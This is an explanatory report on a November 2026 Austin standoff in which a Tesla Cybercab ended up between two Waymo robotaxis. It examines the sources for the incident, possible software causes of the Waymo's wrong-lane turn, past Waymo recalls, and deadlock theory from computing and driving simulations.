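# The November 2026 Austin standoff between a Tesla Cybercab and two Waymo robotaxis

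## Establishing what happened in Austin

On Tuesday, 3 November 2026, Chase Dowling posted a photo on the social network X that he had taken from inside a Tesla Cybercab in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. A robotaxi from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was nose to nose with it. Dowling called the scene a "Robotaxi standoff". When another user asked whether the Waymo was going the wrong way, he replied that it had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind him. He also posted a street-level photo of the Cybercab between the two Waymos.

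Alvarez (2026) wrote up the posts the next day in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, for EVwire, a news site and newsletter for electric-car enthusiasts. No other outlet seems to have covered the standoff. Alvarez cites Dowling's posts as the source and mentions no inquiry to Waymo, Tesla or the city, so everything public about the event comes from one passenger.

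### The photos and the passenger's word

Going by Alvarez's description, the first photo shows a Waymo Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV, stopped head-on in front of the Cybercab, whose screen still reads "Arriving soon". The street-level photo shows all three cars, with the second Waymo just behind the Cybercab. So three robotaxis from two rival companies ended up in a row, two of them face to face. Because this conclusion rests on photos instead of anyone's memory, it is hard to see how it could be wrong unless an image was faked.

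The account of how the cars got there comes entirely from Dowling, because a still photo shows positions but not movements. Dowling says that the Waymo "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane" and that its "compatriot" arrived behind him as this happened. Alvarez writes in the opening line that the Waymo "reportedly" turned into the wrong lane, but the headline drops "reportedly", so anyone who reads only the headline will take the turn as settled.

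American traffic keeps to the right, so a right turn is tight and should normally end in the nearest lane. To finish a right turn facing oncoming traffic, a car has to swing wide and cross the middle of the new street. If Dowling's account is correct, the Cybercab was heading towards the light, and the Waymo came round the corner into the same lane from the other end. In this report, a "wrong-lane turn" means a turn that ends in a lane meant for traffic coming the other way.

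Other events could have produced the same photo. The Waymo could have turned correctly and then pulled out around a parked truck. The street could have had no centre line, or a closed lane. Or the Cybercab could have been the car on the wrong side. The second Waymo's position is slight evidence against that last possibility. It stood behind the Cybercab, so two driving systems from competing companies had apparently both treated the lane as running their way. The second Waymo may simply have been following the Cybercab, but this evidence comes from the photo and not from Dowling's memory. Other Waymos have also been reported on the wrong side of the road. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane* (2026) describes one left of a double yellow line in Inglewood, California, and Motor1 mentions another on a downtown frontage road in Austin.

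### What is missing

Alvarez doesn't give the street or intersection, the time of day, or how long the standoff lasted, and doesn't report how it ended. The front Waymo may have backed up, someone may have come to move it, and Dowling may have finished the trip or walked. Alvarez mentions no contact between the cars but doesn't rule it out, and doesn't say whether anyone was riding in the Waymos. Neither company appears to have made a statement, and no police, city or second eyewitness account has surfaced.

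The time of day can be partly recovered from the identification numbers of Dowling's two photo posts, which appear in Alvarez's links to them. X builds each number from the moment of posting. Dividing the number by 4,194,304 (two to the 22nd power), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The first photo went up at 2:27 p.m. Austin time on 3 November, and the street-level photo followed 8 minutes and 40 seconds later.

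The standoff therefore began before 2:27 p.m. This doesn't establish how long it lasted, since Dowling may have taken both pictures before posting either, or posted the second after the cars had moved. The street-level photo suggests more than a brief pause. Alvarez credits it to Dowling, and the Cybercab is in the frame, so Dowling had presumably got out of the car, which few people would do during a ten-second stop.

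### How to test the account

Dowling's version would be easy to check, starting with the lane markings. On an American two-way street, a yellow line separates the two directions, and drivers on the correct side have it on their left. If the yellow line in the photos is on the Cybercab's left, the Waymo was in the wrong lane, and if it is on the Cybercab's right, the Cybercab was.

A shop front or street sign in the street-level photo could identify the block. Street imagery of that block would then show whether there is a traffic light at the corner, whether the street is one-way, and whether a right turn at the light could put a car where the Waymo stood. If the corner has no light, the account is doubtful. Dowling's trip history in Tesla's app should also give the location, and more quickly. Nobody appears to have published any of these checks.

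Establishing what happened during the turn requires a recording. *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' guide to its rules for driverless cars, lists a recording device among the things a company must vouch for before it may carry passengers commercially with no driver, so all three cars should have recorded something. The front Waymo's data would include its path through the intersection, and the Cybercab's forward cameras may well have filmed the Waymo coming round the corner. Because the cars belong to two competitors, each company's recordings could be checked against the other's, which most traffic disputes don't allow, but neither company seems to have released anything.

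Until one does, the account comes from one side. Dowling was riding in a Tesla, and he blames Tesla's main American competitor. That is no reason to think he invented it, but passengers look at their phones, and he may have missed something. He also gave the explanation in a single sentence of a joking thread, so it carries much less weight than a witness statement.

EVwire also has a slant, though a different one. Alvarez interrupts the story to call robotaxis "worth supporting" and cites Waymo's own safety figures in their favour. If anything, that would soften a story about a Waymo's mistake. The slant probably did more to limit the reporting than to distort it. Alvarez treats the standoff as a funny picture, and so had little reason to name the street.

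### Robotaxis and automated driving systems

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. TxDMV requires the system to be capable of "performing the entire dynamic driving task" and of doing so "on a sustained basis". That task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road. Cruise control that maintains speed and following distance doesn't qualify, because a person still does the rest of the driving.

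Texas counts a car as an automated vehicle if its system can work at Level 4 or 5 on the scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system needs no such person as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the streets, speeds and weather for which its makers built it. Level 5 has no such limits.

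The company must also vouch that the car can reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if the driving system can no longer do its job. A motionless robotaxi may therefore have a fault, or it may be working normally and waiting for the road to clear, and it is impossible to tell which from Dowling's photos.

Private individuals could in principle own automated cars, but *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, observes that "automated vehicle" has become nearly synonymous with "robotaxi", largely because of Waymo, which runs its cars only in fleets. The article also places robotaxis in a long line of shared transport, from steamboats to streetcars, in which the user is not the operator. Dowling, too, was a customer. Tesla's system was responsible for driving his car, and Waymo's was responsible for driving the other two.

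### The two cars

The Waymo in front was a production Jaguar that Waymo had fitted with its own equipment. InsideEVs describes the company's cars as carrying dozens of sensors, lidar and high-definition map data. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. The map matters more here because it should give the car the direction of every lane before its sensors detect any paint, so a wrong-lane turn by a Waymo is puzzling.

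The I-PACE also keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so a person can get in and drive it away. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes an Austin police officer disengaging the driving system of a Waymo that had stopped sideways across a road.

Tesla designed the Cybercab to operate without a driver. Its driving software uses cameras and no lidar, which Tesla justifies by arguing that people drive with their eyes. The version unveiled in October 2024 had two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. If the cars in Austin follow that design, Dowling could not have backed out of the gap himself, however much room the second Waymo had left.

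### Two services in one city

Waymo reached Austin first. On 4 March 2025, Fortune carried an Associated Press story about Uber and Waymo launching a driverless ride service there. Tesla's service followed in June 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the Cybercab more than a year later. *Tesla launches Cybercab in Austin* (Aldis, 2026) covered the launch event for the local station FOX 7 on 3 September 2026, exactly two months before Dowling's posts. There Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a safety monitor, an employee who rides along to step in if needed. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) puts the figure for late July at 380,000, so the service was growing very fast when the Cybercab joined it.

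The state register of automated vehicles gives the best public count of the fleets. On 28 May 2026, Texas began requiring companies to hold a state authorization to run driverless cars commercially, and Insurance Journal reported the first official totals the next day. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026) has a snapshot from 1 September. For November, the sources are 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* (2026), which relays figures from the Tesla news site Teslarati.

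| Date in 2026 | Tesla, all models | Cybercabs among them | Waymo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 42 | no figure | 577 | Insurance Journal |
| 1 September | 314 | 45 | 736 | Platform Aeronaut |
| 10 November | 1,302 | 573 | 1,297 | AutoSpies |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 | 凤凰网 |

The number of Cybercabs stood at 573 from the end of October until 17 November, including the day of Dowling's posts. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the number had nearly doubled to 1,107 by late November, after Tesla added 285 in a single day. Waymo's Texas fleet on 17 November consisted of 874 I-PACEs, the model in Dowling's photo, and 447 Ojais, a newer minivan from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

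These totals overstate how many cars were on the road. A company can register a car well before it carries anyone, and Hale notes that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Riders will have missed some, so the true number in service was probably higher. The register also covers all of Texas, not just Austin.

Tesla announced in October that more than 300 Cybercabs were in service in Austin (EcoPortal, *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin*, 2026). As of mid-November, Austin was still the only city where the public could ride in one. No comparable public count exists for Waymo's Austin fleet.

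Mileage is a better guide to how often a person would meet each fleet's cars on the street. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week ending 18 October, against a weekly average of about 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert notes that the comparison favours Tesla, because it sets the company's best week so far against Waymo's average for April to June. Still, the two services were clearly of the same order of magnitude in Austin by the autumn. Their cars must pass each other many times a day, but nobody publishes a count of how often one obstructs the other.

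## Finding why a robotaxi turns into the wrong lane

No one has published a cause for the Austin turn, and Alvarez doesn't suggest one. Waymo could probably find the cause in the car's records. Waymo has described its software in enough detail for an outsider to list the mistakes that could send a car into oncoming traffic and the evidence each would leave.

### Placing the car on a map

Waymo's automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, relies on a map. Staff make the map by first driving sensor-equipped cars down every street of a new area while lidar builds a 3D picture of it. Waymo (2020) lists lane lines, traffic signals, speed limits and reversible lanes among the features its mappers record. According to Waymo's current description of the system, the car finds its position by matching live sensor data to the map, because GPS signals can drop out.

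The car can get its own position wrong. If the software placed the car one lane width, usually 10 to 12 feet in a city, to the right of its true position, the car could turn into the oncoming lane while following a path that was correct on the map. The log would show a correct turn, but the camera footage would show the yellow line on the car's right. Waymo's cars have two inertial measurement systems, which track movement without outside signals, and a sudden jump of a whole lane in the estimated position wouldn't fit their readings.

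The map can also be out of date. If road crews have moved the centre line or changed a one-way street to two-way, an old map may give the wrong direction for a lane, even though the log would place the car correctly. Waymo's cars look for such changes by comparing the map with their sensor data, and they upload what they find for the rest of the fleet. An investigator could check whether other Waymos had reported a change at the same corner. Reversible lanes are a special case because their direction depends on the time of day. Hoodline's *Driverless Waymo Tries Wrong-Way HOV Move, Snarls Downtown Houston* (2026) describes a Waymo trying to enter one the wrong way.

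An outdated map alone shouldn't cause a wrong-lane turn. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", a starting assumption that the car weighs alongside its live sensor data. The cameras would also have to miss the yellow line, or the software would have to give the map too much weight.

The second Waymo in Austin apparently had a map with the lane running towards the light, which is evidence against a map error. If the front Waymo had the same map, it had the correct direction too. The two cars could have had different versions of the map, but Waymo says it shares road changes across the fleet in real time, so a mismatch probably wouldn't last long.

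### Reading the road and predicting traffic

Next, the car has to find the lanes and the road users around it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component and a slow one. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce labelled objects and embeddings (lists of numbers that carry information in a form people can't read directly). The slow one is a vision-language model, which uses general knowledge to interpret images of rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn round, even if the lanes around the vehicle are clear.

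The fast component could misread the lanes if worn paint, glare or a leftover line from old roadworks shifted the apparent centre line or made a two-way street look one-way. The lane lines in the log would then differ from those in the camera footage. The slow component could instead give a bad prompt, for example by mistaking a row of parked delivery vans for a road closure. The log should then contain that prompt shortly before the car changed its plan.

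The system also predicts many possible paths for each road user. At a right turn, these users include pedestrians on the crossing, cyclists on the inside and cars coming through the intersection. If the system wrongly predicted that a van at the kerb would pull out, it could have rated a wide turn as the safest choice. It could also have wrongly predicted that the Cybercab would stop further back, leaving room to swing out and return. Either mistake would leave a predicted movement in the log that never took place.

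### Choosing a path

The system then generates trajectories, which are planned positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and the car follows one of them. Waymo doesn't appear to have published the rule its cars use to rank trajectories, but a simplified example shows how a badly weighted trade-off could arise.

Suppose a van blocks part of the correct lane. The car can squeeze past it or swing into the oncoming lane, and the software chooses the path with the lower total penalty. Squeezing past carries three units of collision risk, while swinging out carries one unit and a lane violation. If each unit of risk adds a penalty of *r* and a lane violation adds *v*, the total is 3*r* for squeezing past and *r* + *v* for swinging out. The car will swing out whenever *v* is less than 2*r*. If engineers or training set *v* too low, the car will enter the oncoming lane even when it has detected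 everything on the road correctly.

A fault of this kind would be recognisable because the position, lanes and predictions logged before it would all be correct. The log would also contain a safe path in the correct lane ranked below the one the car took, or no such path if the system failed to generate one.

Ranking paths is hard partly because an unusual situation can have several acceptable paths. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo research paper, introduces 4,021 driving clips, about 12 hours of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Researchers usually grade a driving model by how far its planned path is from the one the car took. The paper instead grades a plan by how closely it matches the paths that human raters preferred. This test is for research models, and Waymo's cars may rank paths differently.

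The car may also have left its lane to get round an obstruction, which drivers may generally do if they give way to oncoming traffic. If a truck was parked just past the corner, the car would have turned and passed it in one wide movement, and to a passenger facing the Waymo this would look like a turn straight into the wrong lane. The mistake would then be starting the detour while the Cybercab was approaching. The sensor data would show the truck, and the planned path would return to the correct lane beyond it. Alvarez's description of the street-level photo mentions no truck or cones, but it is only a sentence long.

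Waymo says an independent validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, acting as a "hard backstop". So if a car turns into the wrong lane, both the path generator and the check have failed, unless the path was a lawful detour. One bad input might cause both failures, because the 2025 post says the component that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. The check also can't reject every path that crosses the centre line, or cars would get stuck behind parked trucks. The log should show whether the layer approved the turn and why.

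Waymo's design should make such faults easier to locate than in some rival systems. Its software produces readable descriptions of objects and road layout before it computes steering commands, and an investigator can compare these descriptions with the camera footage. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, among others, is developing end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems alone don't meet Waymo's safety bar.

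But Waymo has also replaced many small specialised models with a few large ones, which pass embeddings to one another. An investigator might therefore find that the software ranked the wrong path first but be unable to explain why.

### Asking a person for help

A person may also have given the car wrong information. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere advises the car while its own system keeps driving, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes its remote staff's work this way. Waymo (2024) explained that a car can ask a person for context about a confusing scene, but doesn't rely solely on the answer and stays in control throughout.

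Wrong advice has already led to an error in Austin. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt about whether the vehicle was "a school bus with active signals". An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

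In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety claims, argues that Waymo's distinction between advising and driving is too neat. He thinks a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. For finding a cause, the record this work leaves matters more than what the work is called. That record can be precise. In the school-bus case, it includes the question the car sent, the answer and the agent's location.

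If a person contributed to the November turn, Waymo should have a record of a similar exchange from the seconds before it. A car waiting at a red light would have had time to send a question. If there was no exchange, investigators could rule out this cause almost immediately.

### Testing a suspected cause

Finding an error in the log doesn't prove that it caused the turn. The car might have had a slightly wrong position estimate and a bad ranking of paths at the same time, and only one of them may have mattered. Engineers can tell by rerunning the turn in simulation with only one of the errors corrected.

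Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. A simple replay of the recording would not be enough, because the other cars would move as they did before, whatever the Waymo did. Waymo (2026), which introduces the company's World Model, shows a simulation in which a Waymo avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. The simulation begins with a real event and continues with camera and lidar data generated by the model. Engineers could presumably start a simulation from the real recording of the Austin turn, correct the map or remove a predicted pedestrian, and see where the car ended up.

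*LaWanle* (2026) is a good example of such a test. It examines why research driving models, none of them Waymo's, fail simple turns in simulation. The failures began with a heading error of a few degrees at the junction, which the models then corrected too little. To check this explanation, the researchers took a turn that their model normally passed and rotated the car 4 degrees towards the inside at the junction entry, and the car left the road. They then took a turn that the model had failed and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, and the model passed. They show only one turn of each kind, but changing the heading error changed the outcome both times, which is much stronger evidence than a log alone.

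A small heading error is unlikely to explain the Austin turn by itself. A car with a constant 4-degree heading error drifts about 7 feet sideways for every 100 feet it travels, so it would take about 170 feet to cross a 12-foot lane. If Dowling is right that the Waymo turned "directly" into the wrong lane, something larger went wrong.

Waymo may well have looked into the turn already. It runs an AI system called the Critic, which reviews driving logs and flags bad driving, including breaches of traffic law. According to the 2025 post, Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation before putting it in the cars. This process can improve the car's behaviour without anyone writing down a cause, so Waymo might fix the turn without the public learning why it happened.

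### Recall 26E035

The best-documented example of a bad trade-off in a Waymo comes from freeways. In a software recall, a company formally notifies the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a safety defect and fixes it by changing software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), written by Waymo, covers 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system, all capable of driverless freeway trips. Waymo submitted a first version on 17 June and another on 2 July.

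Waymo lists 13 events in the report. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo also refers to "other events" without counting them, so the total is higher.

Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. The first explanation is the kind of trade-off described above, in which the car avoids one danger by entering a lane it should stay out of. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix drove past the closure signs without recognising them, but for the Bay Area it gives both explanations, joined by "and/or". It also left the form's separate field for the cause blank. The report therefore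 doesn't show how many of the 13 cars recognised the construction zone and entered it anyway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events, decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating its cars on 16 June. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to allow more remote assistance if a car enters one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car that can drive without a human driver by 29 June.

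The recall makes it credible that a bad trade-off caused the Austin turn, but doesn't prove it. A closed freeway lane normally runs in the same direction as the car, which approaches it at speed among other fast traffic. At a traffic light, the car moves slowly and has to pick a lane on a new street, so different inputs and weights could decide the outcome. Nobody has mentioned construction at the Austin corner. The front Waymo may not have been in the recalled group, which excluded cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a driver.

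Waymo finished installing the new software four months before the standoff, so the same fault could have caused the turn only if the fix was incomplete or didn't extend to city streets. The fix may have been incomplete. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes again in November.

A recall from December 2025 involves conditions closer to those in Austin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still on and its stop arm was still out. Waymo writes in its description of the defect that it designed the system to avoid impeding priority vehicles. This suggests that the sensible aim of keeping out of the way may have overridden that of waiting for children to cross. If so, Waymo's software has made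 bad trade-offs on ordinary streets too, though this one did not involve choosing a lane.

The freeway recall also suggests how fast Waymo can work, since the company began updating its cars 29 days after the Bay Area events. By early December, it had had about as long to investigate the Austin turn, though a single odd turn may get less attention than seven cars in a construction zone.

### Other Waymos on the wrong side of the road

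On Monday, 15 December 2025, a driver in Austin filmed a Waymo driving the wrong way along a frontage road beside Interstate 35. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Waymo then turned into the car park of a Valero petrol station. Waymo told the local news site MySA that it takes "situations like this seriously", but did not give a cause.

*Waymo Spotted Driving Wrong Way Down Busy Street*, Landymore's article for Futurism, almost certainly covers the same event. Both articles describe a Reddit video of a Waymo on the I-35 frontage road pulling into a petrol station, and both take the same company statement from MySA, so they should count as one case. Landymore adds that the car briefly flashed its hazard lights, then signalled one way and turned the other. The hazard lights may mean that the software had detected a problem, but neither article explains how the car came to be facing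 the wrong way. Frontage roads in central Austin generally run one way, so the error was probably entering the road at all rather than choosing the wrong lane.

The February 2026 encounter resembles the standoff more closely, because it also involved a turning Waymo and an oncoming Tesla. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video that a passenger in the Tesla posted on X on 9 February. The Waymo turns onto the road and appears to cross the yellow lines, and the Tesla swerves. The passenger, who posts as Tsla Chan, wrote that the Waymo had entered at "a steeper angle than expected" and praised the Tesla for saving them. Waymo didn't immediately respond to Shaikh's request for comment, and no cause has been made public. Briefly crossing the line during a turn is a smaller error than ending up in the oncoming lane,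 but a car that has the centre line in the wrong place or chooses a poor path could make either error.

Later that month, Samuels's *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn't Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic* described a video Tyler Crawford filmed from inside a Waymo in Austin as it appeared to drive towards oncoming traffic. Crawford said the car had first turned into an active construction zone. Waymo had not answered Samuels's request for comment when the article appeared. The article also mentions a Waymo that turned into opposing traffic near Arizona State University after a light changed. That incident is the closest match to Dowling's account of a wrong-lane turn at a light.

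In June 2026, Kimoon Kim filmed a Waymo stopped on the wrong side of the road in Inglewood, near Century and Crenshaw boulevards, in heavy World Cup traffic. ABC7 Los Angeles reports that the Waymo then cut Kim off to get back into the correct lane. Its report gives no cause and includes no comment from Waymo. *Texas Road Scare As Waymo Reportedly Veers Into Oncoming Lane* (Jessica, 2026) reports that a Reddit user in Austin posted a video the same month of another Waymo in the wrong lane.

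Without the logs, one can only judge what went wrong in these cases from the cars' surroundings. Crawford's construction zone and the Inglewood traffic would each give a car a reason to leave its lane, so a detour or a bad trade-off fits those cases better than an outdated map. The February video and the Arizona case fit an error in the turn itself. The Austin standoff could belong with either pair, depending on whether something was blocking the correct lane just past the light.

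## Working out why none of the cars could move

The front Waymo's turn into the wrong lane, whatever its cause, explains how it came to face the Cybercab, but not why the cars then stayed where they were. Two human drivers in that position would usually wave to each other and back up a few feet. The obvious suspicion is a deadlock, in which each car waits for another to move first, so none moves.

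The theory comes from computing, where one program may hold a file while it waits for a disk, and a second may hold the disk while it waits for the file, so neither can continue. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that together define such a state and applies them to a jam in which four cars block the corners of a square. The same test works for Austin if we treat the patch of road under each car as the "resource".

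### The four conditions

Mutual exclusion means that only one party can use a resource at a time. It holds on any road, because two cars can't occupy the same patch. The "wait for" condition requires each party to keep what it has while it waits for more. A car can't give up its patch until it has another to move to, so this condition also held, at least as long as no car backed up.

"No preemption" means that nobody can take a resource away by force. Coffman and colleagues' traffic jam meets this condition only if no outside agent can remove the cars, which they assume. In Austin, the condition held until someone came to move a car, if anyone did. A robotaxi deadlock therefore needn't be permanent, but it can last until help arrives.

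The remaining condition is circular wait, a chain in which each party waits for something the next one holds, and the last waits for the first. This is the condition in doubt in Austin, because it depends on where each car was trying to go. If the front Waymo planned to continue along the lane, it needed the Cybercab's patch of road and the Cybercab needed the Waymo's, so the wait was circular. If it planned to back up and change lanes, it needed nothing the Cybercab held, and the standoff was one stationary car with two others stuck in front of it. The photos can't show which it planned, but the planned path in the Waymo's log would.

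Coffman and colleagues also describe ways to prevent deadlock, which they credit to an engineer named Havender. One is to put all resources in a fixed order and make every program request them in that order, which makes a circle of waiting impossible. Traffic lanes work in much the same way, because all the cars in a lane take its patches of road in the same order, so a car can wait only for those ahead of it. A car in the wrong lane takes the patches in reverse, and one such car is enough to close a circle. Another of Havender's methods makes a program release what it holds if it can't get what it needs next, which for a car means backing up.

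### Who blocked whom

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents such situations as a graph, with a point for each car and an arrow from each car to the one it is waiting for. Any loop of arrows is a deadlock. The paper's software draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and the two cars' predicted paths overlapped in space and time just before it stopped.

If the front Waymo was still trying to drive on, the Austin graph has three arrows. One goes from the front Waymo to the Cybercab, one goes from the Cybercab to the front Waymo, and one goes from the rear Waymo to the Cybercab. The first two form a loop. The rear Waymo is outside it because neither of the other cars needs its space to go forward. If the Cybercab tries to reverse, it needs the rear Waymo's space while the rear Waymo is waiting for it to go forward, so those two cars form a second loop.

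The front Waymo could have freed all three cars by itself by backing up, steering right and passing the Cybercab in its own lane. By a rough calculation, an SUV of its size with its wheels fully turned needs a gap of about six feet, plus a safety margin, to clear a car directly ahead, so a short reverse would probably have been enough. But the Waymo had just come round a corner, and traffic from the light may have filled the space behind it. Reversing towards an intersection is risky even when the space is empty. If a parked truck had caused the wide turn, it might also have blocked the Waymo's way back into its lane.

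The Cybercab had worse options. It could back up only after the rear Waymo did, so two cars from rival companies had to move in the right order. The rear Waymo could back up only if nothing had stopped behind it. With enough room, the Cybercab could also have pulled out to its left and driven around the front Waymo, but that would have put it on the wrong side of the road close to a traffic light.

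### Why cautious software waits

A driving system's predictions of where other road users will go get vaguer the further ahead they reach. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), a University of Georgia paper on automated cars that share information, reports that its own predictor's best guess was off by an average of 0.5 metres over the first two seconds and by 2 metres at four seconds, more than half a lane width. In a tight space, the places where other cars might be can soon cover the whole road, leaving a car no option but to stand still.

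Their planner normally accepts a path if the chance of avoiding every predicted collision is at least 70%. It gets this figure by multiplying the chances of avoiding each road user separately:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A path with an 80% chance of staying clear of one neighbouring car would pass. If it had the same chance of staying clear of a second car, its chance of staying clear of both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and it would fail, although it would have passed with either car alone. Multiplying the chances treats the two cars as independent, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

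They also measured how often caution kept cars from finishing their routes. If no path passes the test, their planner can take one from which the car could still brake safely. When they removed this option, simulated cars were blocked or ran out of time on 30 of 85 routes instead of 18. Another planner in the same tests, TCP, hit fewer pedestrians and fixed objects than theirs, but was blocked or ran out of time on 41 routes.

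Roboticists have long known about this problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a "freezing robot" that stops in a crowd because its planner rates every path as unsafe, even though a way through usually exists. Trautman and Krause argue that people get through crowds by making room for one another, and that a planner that doesn't account for this will freeze however well it predicts each person. They therefore think that making predictions more certain, as other researchers had tried to do, misses the main cause. When they compared a model of this mutual avoidance with recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it did about as well as the pedestrians or better.

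That solution works less well when both cars drive themselves. If each car's software predicts that the other will make room, both drive up until they are nose to nose, and if each predicts that the other won't, both wait. The right prediction depends on what the car itself will do, which its software hasn't yet decided.

Excessive caution may not explain why the Waymos couldn't move, though. WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes them as much more assertive than before. At a four-way stop in San Francisco, one set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. More assertive driving would get a car out of some standoffs, but it could also bring two cars closer together before either stops, leaving less room to steer out.

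### Deadlocks in simulation

Cheng and colleagues show that automated cars can deadlock even with perfect perception. They put groups of up to about six cars into CARLA, a driving simulator, and gave each car the true positions of everything around it. All the cars in a test used the same software, either Roach (a neural network trained by trial and error) or OpenCDA (a modular system whose cars exchange messages). The tests took place at a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge.

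The STCLocker program then tried to create deadlocks. It shifted the cars' starting times so that they would reach the same spot together, and it changed their routes so that more paths crossed. Whenever the graph of waiting cars contained a loop, the program flagged a deadlock, and the researchers watched the recording to check. They also ran random scenarios for comparison. The counts below are averages over five runs, summed across the four road layouts. Each run included two hours of testing.

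| Driving software | Scenarios | Flagged deadlocks | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | Guided by STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | Guided by STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

In one of the Roach cases, a car turning right and a car going straight stopped for each other at an intersection and stayed there. This is fairly close to Dowling's account, except that the Austin Waymo had apparently finished its turn.

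OpenCDA's messages didn't prevent deadlocks. OpenCDA and Roach had nearly the same number of confirmed cases in the guided tests, and OpenCDA had four times as many in the random ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenCDA's cooperation rules are sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions. But the two systems differ in far more than messages, so the comparison doesn't show that messages cause more deadlocks. The guided counts also don't measure how common deadlocks are in normal traffic, because the program was trying to cause them.

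People rejected about 60% of the OpenCDA cases that the program had flagged as deadlocks in the guided tests. The program had a full record of every car's movements and still often misclassified ordinary stops as deadlocks, so two photos are weak evidence that the cars in Austin were deadlocked.

### Breaking a tie

A small example, which doesn't describe Waymo's or Tesla's software, shows how two careful cars can stay stuck and what would free them. In it, two cars face each other in a lane, with free road behind both. In each round, each car independently backs up with probability *p*. If exactly one backs up, it makes room and the jam clears. If neither does, nothing changes. If both do, they drive forward again and meet in the same place.

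The chance that the first car backs up and the second stays is *p*(1 − *p*). The opposite outcome has the same chance, so the jam clears in any one round with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected number of rounds is 1 divided by this probability. The probability peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5, so the jam takes at least two rounds to clear on average. If the cars rarely reverse, with *p* = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.18 and the expected number of rounds rises to about 5.6. The results are the same for *p* = 0.9, because the cars usually both back up.

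Under a fixed rule, *p* is either 0 or 1, and the jam never clears. Both cars always wait when *p* is 0, and both always back up when it is 1, so they move without making progress, which is known as a livelock. Two cars with the same fixed rule in mirror-image positions do the same thing every time, so waiting longer doesn't help.

A priority rule works because it makes the cars behave differently. If one car backs up with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one backs up and clears the jam is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This equals 1 if one car always backs up and the other never does. Random delays work nearly as well. If each car picks one of ten waiting times at random, and the car with the shorter wait backs up while the other stays put, they tie one time in ten.

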